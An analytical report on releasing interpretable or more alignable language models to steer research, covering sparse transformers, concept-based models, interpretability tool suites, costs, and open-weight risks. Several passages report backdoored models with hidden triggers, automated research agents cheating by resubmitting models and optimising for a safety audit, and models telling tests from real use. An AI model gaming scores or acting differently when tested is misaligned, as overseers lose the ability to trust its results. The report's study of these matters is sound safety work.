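Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to find circuits, without training a new model. The team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the small version of GPT-2, and a single matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Their method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train their replacements. OpenAI's work influenced this research, which made GPT-2 and Qwen easier to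 study.

### Other models designed to be understood

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may hurt performance less than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories. In their main model, each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can affect the output for any token. They tested how easily another AI model could describe each neuron and predict when it would be active. The main model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction error and 0.5 for guessing.

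Their 35 models differ in M, which sets the number of neurons, and K, the number that can be active. The prediction error approximately follows

error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider offsets the increase. This penalty is far smaller than OpenAI's 100 to 1,000 times, but the two figures come from different models and measure different things. A five-layer model trained on children's stories is also far less capable than a useful assistant. The group released all 35 models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training, mainly so that others could test interpretability methods on a model whose true units they know.

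Guide Labs took a different approach and built a much larger model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model that breaks its predictions down into concepts. An ordinary model turns its final internal state directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first expresses that state in terms of concepts, so that

score of a token = contributions of known concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + remainder

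The model uses about 33,000 known concepts, each with a readable label, and about 100,000 more that it found during training. If a concept adds 2 to the score of the word "gene", setting its contribution to zero lowers the score by exactly 2. An operator should therefore be able to weaken an unwanted concept without retraining the model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the company built to extract concepts from millions of documents and use them to label more than a trillion tokens. The extra part of the network makes up 4% of the parameters. The team trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much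 computing.

Steerling-8B takes less compute than a weight-sparse model, partly because less of its computation is explained. The last step of a prediction can be broken down into concepts, but an ordinary dense transformer still determines which concepts are active. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions, but this includes discovered concepts that nobody labelled in advance.

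Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Steerling-8B's concepts give real control over the model. They used 400 short medical cases, in 144 of which the patient was in danger. The model recognised 51 of these. The team then adjusted the concepts most closely linked to each type of danger. In the cases doctors had written for the study, their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had previously caught. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29.

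This result is poor for Steerling-8B, but not decisive. The released model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the team judged its answers by searching for keywords, so some of the changes could be noise. The team also chose the concepts statistically, and someone who knew the model better might have chosen more useful ones. Still, seeing a concept's exact contribution evidently doesn't guarantee that changing it will have the desired effect.

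Guide Labs released the weights of Steerling-8B and the code for running it, but on its software page it directs anyone who wants to train or fine-tune the model to contact the company. Fine-tuning was the most common use of open weights in the CSET study, so this restriction removes one of the main reasons researchers adopt a model. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest public language model designed to be interpretable, and uses it to demonstrate a way of drawing network diagrams.

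### Gemma Scope

Researchers who want to understand an ordinary transformer often use a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, in which many features are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. If x is the list of numbers, the autoencoder calculates

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f has one entry for each feature and is much longer than x. The function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second equation tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few features that remain. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

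(difference between x and x̂)² + λ × number of active features

A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they work out what each one means by reading the passages where it is active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows a feature that responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations at a single point. A related tool, the transcoder, instead approximates what an MLP does to its input, which makes it better suited to tracing a calculation from one layer to the next.

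Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training sparse autoencoders for a whole model limits what researchers outside industry can do with them. DeepMind therefore trained more than 400 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. This took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter model itself. DeepMind openly aimed to influence what people study, saying in its announcement that it hoped Gemma 2 would become "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

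Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended the project to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage and the training of more than a trillion parameters. The suite includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of both the base and chat models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). By then, DeepMind's interpretability team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team released the suite anyway because it hoped others would still find the tools useful.

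An experiment by Basu and colleagues shows how a ready-made suite can help researchers. They wanted a sparse autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare with Steerling-8B, but found none available, so they trained their own on 62,662 tokens from the 400 medical cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, whereas DeepMind aimed for between 10 and 150 in its autoencoders for Gemma. Adjusting the features they had linked to danger changed none of the model's decisions. The method may be at fault rather than this particular autoencoder, but a group using Gemma could have started with a much better one.

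Training courses can give new researchers another reason to use Gemma, since those who learn on it will have working code for it when they start their own projects. DeepMind said in its announcement that ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, would replace the 2024 Gemma Scope tools in its exercises with the new ones. Neuronpedia lets people explore both suites in a web browser.

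Gemma has still not become a general research default, and it was far behind Qwen and Llama in Dunivin's counts for early 2026. Interpretability is a small part of language model research, so Gemma could be the usual choice there without much effect on those counts.

### Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software that draws an "attribution graph", a partial map of the steps a model takes to produce a particular output. The software uses transcoders to stand in for the model's MLPs. If it also holds the attention patterns fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature becomes a multiplication, and the software can calculate which features contributed most to the output. Researchers can then test the graph by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

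Anthropic's models are closed, so the examples for its software used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs depend on transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. This is a small-scale example of the increasing returns Arthur described, because DeepMind's tools made Gemma easy for Anthropic's software to support, and the software then made Gemma more useful to the next researcher.

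How accurately these tools describe a model is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues could test this on their sparse model because they knew which neurons it used. They scored how well each neuron's output matched the closest feature a tool had found, with 1 being a perfect match. Transcoders averaged 0.709 and sparse autoencoders 0.465. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model, a transcoder spanning several layers could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations, which gave the right output but hid the real process.

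Ready-made suites of sparse autoencoders may also become less important. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's circuits with as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If this holds widely, researchers could trace circuits in any open-weight model without waiting for a company to train hundreds of autoencoders for it, and Gemma would lose much of its advantage.

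### Safer training in an ordinary transformer

A developer can also make a model easier to align by changing its training without changing its architecture. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it stated that it had not directly trained the models' written reasoning to look a particular way. Korbak and colleagues had warned about such training, and OpenAI hoped that avoiding it would make the reasoning more useful for detecting misbehaviour. Outsiders can't fully verify OpenAI's statement because it did not publish the training data or code.

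In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can usually undo its safety training by fine-tuning it. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. The team released both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can study what the filtering changed.

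Researchers can fine-tune or examine the models in both releases with the tools they already use for ordinary transformers, so these models avoid most of the disadvantage that a new architecture has in Arthur's model.

### Which releases did outsiders use most?

The fairest single measure of use is the number of papers in which people outside the developer ran the released model or tool. This excludes papers that only cite the release or that train new models using the same idea. The large counts by Dunivin and by Dong and colleagues cover language models but not interpretability tools, so for most of these releases there are only individual examples of outside use.

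| Release | Outsiders who ran it | Other outside use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (November 2025) | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Drori and Yan, Huang and colleagues worked with the idea |
| Steerling-8B (February 2026) | Basu and colleagues | A diagram of its architecture |
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) and Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Stanford's AxBench; Anthropic's circuit-tracing project | ARENA's course |
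| Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools (May 2025) | No published count | Neuronpedia hosts them |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | 6.4% of papers comparing model families and 0.7% of those using one, in early 2026 | |
| Deep Ignorance (August 2025) | No published count | |

(AxBench, from 2025, is a test of methods for steering language models, and used Gemma Scope's autoencoders.)

These examples give only a minimum count, and the true totals could be many times higher. A paper can use a sparse autoencoder without naming it in the title or abstract, so a search would easily miss that paper. DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, information hidden in models and safer training, but doesn't say how many papers used it or separate its own work from other people's. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face doesn't track downloads, so they can't be used to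 estimate the totals either.

The table gives enough evidence to rank gpt-oss far ahead. Even a few per cent of the papers in Dunivin's collection is hundreds of papers, and no plausible undercount of OpenAI's sparse transformers or Steerling-8B would close that gap. Gemma Scope probably comes next, since another major AI company and a training course both built on it, but it had a 16-month head start on the sparse transformers. There is too little evidence to rank the sparse transformers against Steerling-8B.

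Most researchers who used gpt-oss probably wanted a capable free model from OpenAI to compare with others, so the figure for gpt-oss doesn't show that they cared about its written reasoning. The people who ran the sparse transformers and Steerling-8B chose those models for their unusual designs, and were already studying how to interpret or steer language models.

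## What would it take to make a more alignable design the default?

A release like OpenAI's sparse transformers or Steerling-8B can change how companies build AI only if it reaches well beyond interpretability researchers. Academics with no special interest in the design have to adopt and improve it. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, then have to build with it.

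| Link in the chain | What has happened so far | What supporters still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Release | OpenAI and Guide Labs have released models designed to be understood | Somebody can afford one good enough for ordinary research |
| Adoption by academics | Researchers moved to Qwen, and the newest Qwen models are hybrids | They would also move to a design whose main attraction is safety |
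| Improvement | University researchers helped to develop the layers that hybrids use | They could do as much for a design that is easier to understand |
| Use by frontier laboratories | Large developers have adopted hybrids and cheaper kinds of attention | They would adopt a design because it is easier to understand |

### Where is the chain weakest?

Use by frontier laboratories looks weakest, since there is no known case of a large developer adopting an architecture because it was easier to understand. This is only moderate evidence, because nobody has yet offered these companies a competitive model that was also much easier to understand.

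Weight-sparse transformers are held back partly by hardware. Gao and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Chips support one regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every four numbers, but it can at most double the speed, and the team usually gained less than that. Even a chip built for scattered zeros would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. They conclude that sparse models can't match dense ones in hardware efficiency. Better training methods could still narrow the part of the gap that isn't due to hardware, for example by reviving the many neurons that stop responding during training.

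Adoption may be the bigger obstacle for designs with smaller penalties. Guide Labs reported only a small penalty for its concept-based design, so a company couldn't easily reject it for that reason alone. But the restriction on fine-tuning its Steerling-8B model will probably deter many academics.

There is better evidence that outsiders can improve a design once they have it. Grazzi and colleagues described a change that lets recurrent layers reverse their memory, and Merrill and colleagues used it in Olmo Hybrid. Merrill's team also compared 14 variants of the architecture at seven sizes, none above about a billion parameters. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, these experiments together took roughly a tenth as much as the final model. A university group could run some of them, though it probably couldn't train the final model.

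### The best case for the strategy

A research default can influence frontier laboratories even if they never adopt its architecture, because they hire people who learned on it and use methods academics developed on it.

There is little evidence on whether people who learn on a particular model go on to change what their employers build. Courses such as ARENA train newcomers on particular models, and Drori brought work on OpenAI's sparse transformers to Anthropic as a fellow, but nobody has tracked the outcomes.

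There is more evidence about whether methods transfer between models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that developed training methods on small open-weight models. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used sparse transformers to develop their method for explaining individual weights, because those models make it possible now. They expect to use it on ordinary models once someone finds a readable way to divide up those models' weights.

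The two routes are in tension. Methods are more likely to transfer if the research model closely resembles the models companies use, but a more alignable architecture has to differ from those models. If a group releases a very unusual model, academics may develop excellent methods that work only on that model. OpenAI's bridges between sparse and dense models are an attempt to avoid this. A safer choice would be a design that changes the ordinary transformer only a little, or changes only its training. Companies could then benefit from the methods even if they ignored the design.

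### What would the release need?

Researchers who don't care about alignment need another reason to use the model. The most obvious is that it works well, which is hard to achieve. Olmo Hybrid slightly outperformed Olmo 3, but both were well behind Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained with almost seven times as much computing. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, Olmo Hybrid averaged 55.1 on mathematics and 32.4 on code, against Qwen's 67.2 and 46.2. A new design doesn't have to beat Qwen at everything, but a researcher who wants a strong base for a new reasoning method has little reason to choose a model this far behind.

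A more alignable model should also be released in several sizes, including one of about 2 billion parameters and one near the usual 8 billion. Anthropic's agents tried hundreds of ideas on small models, most of them with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the team then tested the best ideas on larger models. Running every attempt on a large model would have been too expensive, but the team needed larger models to check whether the results held at scale.

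Researchers also need an ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison. Ai2 saved money because it had already trained Olmo 3. The match was imperfect, though, because the team changed the data mixture and the learning-rate schedule (how quickly the weights change during training). Another group could also use Olmo 3 for comparison and pay for one large training run instead of two.

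Getting common software to support a new design takes more work than it may seem. At least five of Olmo Hybrid's 22 authors worked on making the new layers run in existing programs for training or using models, even though Alibaba was also using the architecture and a fast public library for it already existed. A design that only a safety group wanted would probably need more of the group's own engineers, because no large company would be fixing the same bugs.

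Somebody then has to keep the software working for years. When Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with older models, they found that version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, no longer ran two recurrent models, xLSTM and Google's RecurrentGemma, though both were at most about two years old. They went back to an earlier version, but a researcher who only wanted one more model for a comparison might well have skipped these two. Researchers were still using Pythia three and a half years after its release, so a group that hopes to change the default should plan to maintain its models for at least that long.

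### What would it cost?

A common rule estimates the computing needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each token. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Olmo Hybrid's main training run,

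6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

An H100 in a well-run training job does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak. At that rate, the job would take about 175,000 processor-hours, or two weeks on 512 processors, and cost about $350,000 at $2 per processor-hour. In Ai2's speed tests, Olmo Hybrid processed about 8,200 tokens a second, apparently on each H100, which gives a similar total of 203,000 processor-hours.

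Two dollars an hour is now too low a figure for renting an H100. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An index that combines several kinds of rental, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, puts the price at $2.82. Advertised prices are higher, with a median of $3.53 across 36 listings in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices may soon fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing for rent.

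| What the group trains | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.82 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens | $0.35 million | $0.49 million | $0.62 million |
| The same, plus a matching ordinary transformer | $0.70 million | $0.99 million | $1.24 million |
| One model with as much computing as Qwen3 8B | $2.4 million | $3.4 million | $4.2 million |
| A weight-sparse model as capable as the first row's, at 100 times the computing | $35 million | $49 million | $62 million |
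| The same, at 1,000 times the computing | $350 million | $494 million | $618 million |

The last two rows use the overhead that Gao and colleagues reported for weight-sparse training. At the upper end, a sparse model as capable as a mid-sized academic model would take as much compute to train as a leading commercial system. At the lower end, training it on 512 processors would still take almost four years. These figures are extrapolated from very small models, and nobody knows whether the overhead would grow or shrink in larger ones.

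With the same overhead, a sparse model that cost $350,000 to train would be only as capable as an ordinary model that cost $350 to $3,500. That is roughly the range between Pythia's versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, both of which are too weak for most current research. A hybrid or a model with a small interpretability penalty would cost about the same as an ordinary one. The choice of design therefore affects the price far more than any likely change in the rental market.

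Staff may cost more than computing for one of these cheaper designs. The later stages of Olmo Hybrid's base training added only 5% more tokens, about 300 billion. But two engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million over three years, more than the computing for a matched pair of models at any of these prices. A philanthropic foundation or a public institute could pay for all of this, though it might find it harder to commit to the later years of maintenance than to the training run.

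### Should frontier laboratories have to release small copies?

A government could instead require companies to supply the research models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory that releases a frontier model must release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar architecture, and the same training data and objectives. It would also learn from the larger model's outputs (distillation). Anyone could use it under a permissive licence. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and then mandatory, with fines for companies that didn't comply.

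This would solve the adoption problem for methods, because academics would be working on models very similar to the systems they want to make safer. But it wouldn't promote a more alignable design. The analog has to resemble the company's own architecture, so if frontier laboratories moved to designs that were harder to oversee, the default research model would become harder to oversee too. Outsiders could at least find out what those designs were like, whereas they currently have to guess whether the leading closed models are hybrids.

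The proposal depends on methods carrying over from small models to very large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Researchers had trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to misbehave whenever it saw a hidden trigger, and a steering vector stopped the misbehaviour. When they translated the vector for a Qwen model three times as large and a Llama model six times as large, the trigger went from working nearly every time to less than 5% of the time in both. In another experiment, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in a Llama model with 8 billion.

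These experiments succeeded, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. The biggest jump in size was eightfold in the steering experiments and less than fivefold in Anthropic's. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. A hidden trigger that researchers planted deliberately may also be easier to remove than a problem that arose by itself.

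Their cost estimate is also too low. They allow 5,700 processor-hours to train an analog with 8 billion parameters, and $92,759 for the whole project. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, 5,700 hours on H100s would cover about 170 billion tokens. Companies train on trillions, and the proposal asks for the same data. Training on six trillion tokens would take about 200,000 hours, or nearly $2.5 million at their rate of $12.29 an hour. Distillation might reduce the amount of text needed. Even the higher figure is only around 1% of what a leading system costs, so their argument that large companies could easily afford it still holds.

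Their main historical evidence is Meta's release of Llama, which they call a natural experiment in releasing analogs. Llama does show that academics will use a good free model in great numbers, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the proposal:

- Llama was Meta's main line of models. It wasn't a small copy of a more capable closed one, so its history can't show whether work on a copy helps to make the original safer.
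- Much of the evidence consists of citations, downloads and approving stars on GitHub, which measure popularity. Upadhyay and colleagues also count more than 60 safety studies and say that several of the resulting tools later transferred to closed frontier models, but they give no source for that transfer.
- They say that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid service, again without a source. Meta had hardly any such revenue to lose, because it was not yet charging for its models.

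Meta's later retreat from open releases gives some support for legally requiring them, but not for the claim that they cost a company nothing. A requirement would at least make the supply of research models more predictable.

### What do automated researchers change?

All of this assumes that people do the research. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten measurable alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They used small models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Olmo families. For each failure:

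1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others proposed training methods, read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.
3. Each method had about half an hour to train the model on one processor, and couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data.
4. A separate program scored the result and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

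The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as a share of one half. The team combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that scored 40%, 40% and 5% on three tests would have an ordinary average of 28% but a geometric mean of 20%.

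For every failure, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people couldn't see their results and revise, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The agents also reduced the failures only partially. In two full runs on sycophancy, they achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

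Agents like these could plausibly make it easier to adapt tools to a new design, but this is an inference, because none of them tried. Adapted software is easy to check because its outputs should match those of a slow, trusted version, and agents do well when a computer can score their attempts. If a few agents could write most of the missing tools in a week, an unfamiliar architecture would lose much of the disadvantage it has under increasing returns.

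Automated research could also strengthen the existing defaults. The agents mostly followed the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of the same established approach, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 29% to 21%, although this was a single run. Agents would have less literature to draw on for a new architecture than for an ordinary transformer.

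Frontier laboratories may also come to need academics less. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates how well it did. Still, Anthropic got this result without any outside group's model, or any outside ideas beyond those already in public datasets and papers.

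Agents still need a score to improve, and people built the tests they used. Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Someone also has to check for cheating, which the team caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Academics may therefore influence frontier laboratories more by creating new tests and discovering new failures than by developing training methods, which agents can already search for at about $4 an hour.

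If agents do a growing share of safety research, whoever sets up their experiments will choose the models the agents study. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.5, from the generation in which Alibaba switched to hybrids, for three of the ten failures. A safety group might find it easier to get its design into a few of these experiments than to persuade thousands of academics to use it, but only if the design takes little compute to train. If training took 100 times as long, a half-hour attempt would take 50 hours, which is longer than the agents had for their entire search.

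## What are the costs and risks of releasing a model to steer research?

A group that releases a model so that researchers will study its design can't choose who else downloads it. Criminals may use the model, and companies may use what researchers learn from it to build more powerful AI. The researchers may also spend years on a design that turns out to be no safer than the usual one.

### Why nobody can take back a release

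On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A developer couldn't disable an open-weight model for everyone, because other people hold copies of it.

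The company that runs a closed model can also screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons development, and shut down accounts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, a downloaded model has no such filters, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues made such retraining harder by leaving text about biological weapons out of the training data. Their approach is less promising for hacking, because fixing security flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them.

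Testing a model before release can't remove the risk. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so developers may miss a dangerous ability. They can add a safeguard to a closed model when they discover the problem, but with open weights they must get the safeguards right before release. Releasing the same model openly therefore requires a wider margin of safety.

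### How far behind are open models?

The danger that a release adds depends on what people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each major open-weight model lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index of general ability. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

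*Open-weight models* collects similar measurements by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a similar measurement for the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR.

| What the measure covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
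| General ability on 3 December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days | Raschka |
| The same, for American models only (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber abilities, such as finding security flaws, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Even a lag of a few months makes a practical difference while models improve this fast. In Mozilla's data, the tasks that closed models can complete double in length about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

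2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can finish a job that takes a person 12 hours, the best open model can finish one that takes a person about seven.

The lag in cyber abilities matters most for misuse. It is about as long as the American lag and longer than the others in the table. It gives defenders about half a year to use a closed model's cyber abilities before attackers can download a model that has them. All these figures compare models the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

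### Did October 2026 settle the argument about hacking?

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026, is an early test of what happens when anyone can download a strong hacking model. In late September, Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Epoch later found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

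Lambert had opposed restrictions on open weights since at least April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed many people. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert admitted that this risk was harder to dismiss than earlier, more hypothetical warnings about GPT-4 and biological weapons. By 6 October, in a post on Interconnects, Lambert was more confident. GLM-5.3 seemed to match Mythos, and there was little public sign of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April.

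Over the next few weeks, people disclosed so many critical security flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code management platform GitLab, that the month became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it". Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change software companies would have to make, and wished the earlier post had given more credit to safety advocates who had discussed the problem reasonably. But Lambert pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it.

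October's events are weaker evidence against open weights than they may seem, because a rise in disclosed flaws doesn't show whether people found them with open or closed models, or whether attackers exploited the flaws before developers could release fixes. The quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence for open weights, because attackers also need time to adopt a new tool.

There is also reason to expect strong models to help defenders more than attackers. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it. But Saxe also says that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and training it further themselves. Defenders could get most of the benefit from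 closed models that a company monitors. Saxe's case for also releasing more open weights rests partly on a concern other than security, the danger of American companies abandoning that market.

### Are small models safe enough, and strong enough to be useful?

Almost none of this danger applies to the models most researchers use. If a safety group released a 7-billion-parameter model with an unusual design, attackers would gain next to nothing, because they can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

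A weak model may teach researchers less about strong ones because it may lack the abilities that safety researchers need to study. For instance, if a model can't tell when someone is testing it, researchers can't use it to study how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

Small models will also become more capable. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. If this continues, a model that fits on one card in late 2027 could do much of what the best closed models can do now. A group that planned to release a new generation of models every year or two would therefore have to reassess the danger each time, and might eventually have to stop releasing them.

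*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a developer decides how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. A safety group could apply this by keeping its model well below the best open-weight model in any dangerous ability. Its model could still be fairly strong, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Training costs would probably stop most groups long before they reached this limit.

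### Does a release speed up dangerous work too?

A release that encourages research encourages all kinds of research, including work to make AI more powerful. For example, the burst of activity that Habibi measured after LLaMA's release covered every kind of coding by language-model researchers, and there is no reason to think most of it concerned safety.

Researchers have argued for years about a narrower version of this problem, whether to publish interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues for publishing because far more people work on making models capable than on understanding them, so publication helps the smaller field more in relative terms. Another participant, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, adds that academics will publish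 something anyway, and that many would work directly on capabilities if they didn't work on interpretability.

The most serious objection is that progress on alignment may be inseparable from progress on capabilities. One participant calls them "all one tech tree", because understanding a network well enough to align it also means understanding it well enough to improve it. On this view, current interpretability research is safe to publish only because it isn't yet good enough to help much with alignment either. The participant compares it to quantum mechanics, which can't be split neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

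*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives an example from December 2022, when researchers who had drawn on interpretability work proposed H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), an architecture that could handle longer texts than a transformer. H3 is a state space model, a relative of the recurrent layers in today's hybrids. One reader replied that researchers had credited interpretability with other advances too, but that none of these had contributed to the leading models or lasted as models grew.

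That reply looks weaker now, because Mamba's designers took part of their architecture from H3 a year later, and IBM and Nvidia have both used Mamba-2 layers in large models. However, other researchers were working on state space models before H3, so developers might have arrived at something similar without any interpretability research. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* similarly argues that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The reader who doubted H3's importance was still cautious about the future, because so few advances of any kind last that the record so far is only mildly reassuring, and a single exception could have a very large effect.

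Some people would accept faster AI progress in exchange for better interpretability tools. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who compares interpretability software to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. Keeping the software secret would prevent most such changes. 1a3orn would prefer that everyone could easily look inside their models, even if that put AI six months further ahead five years from now.

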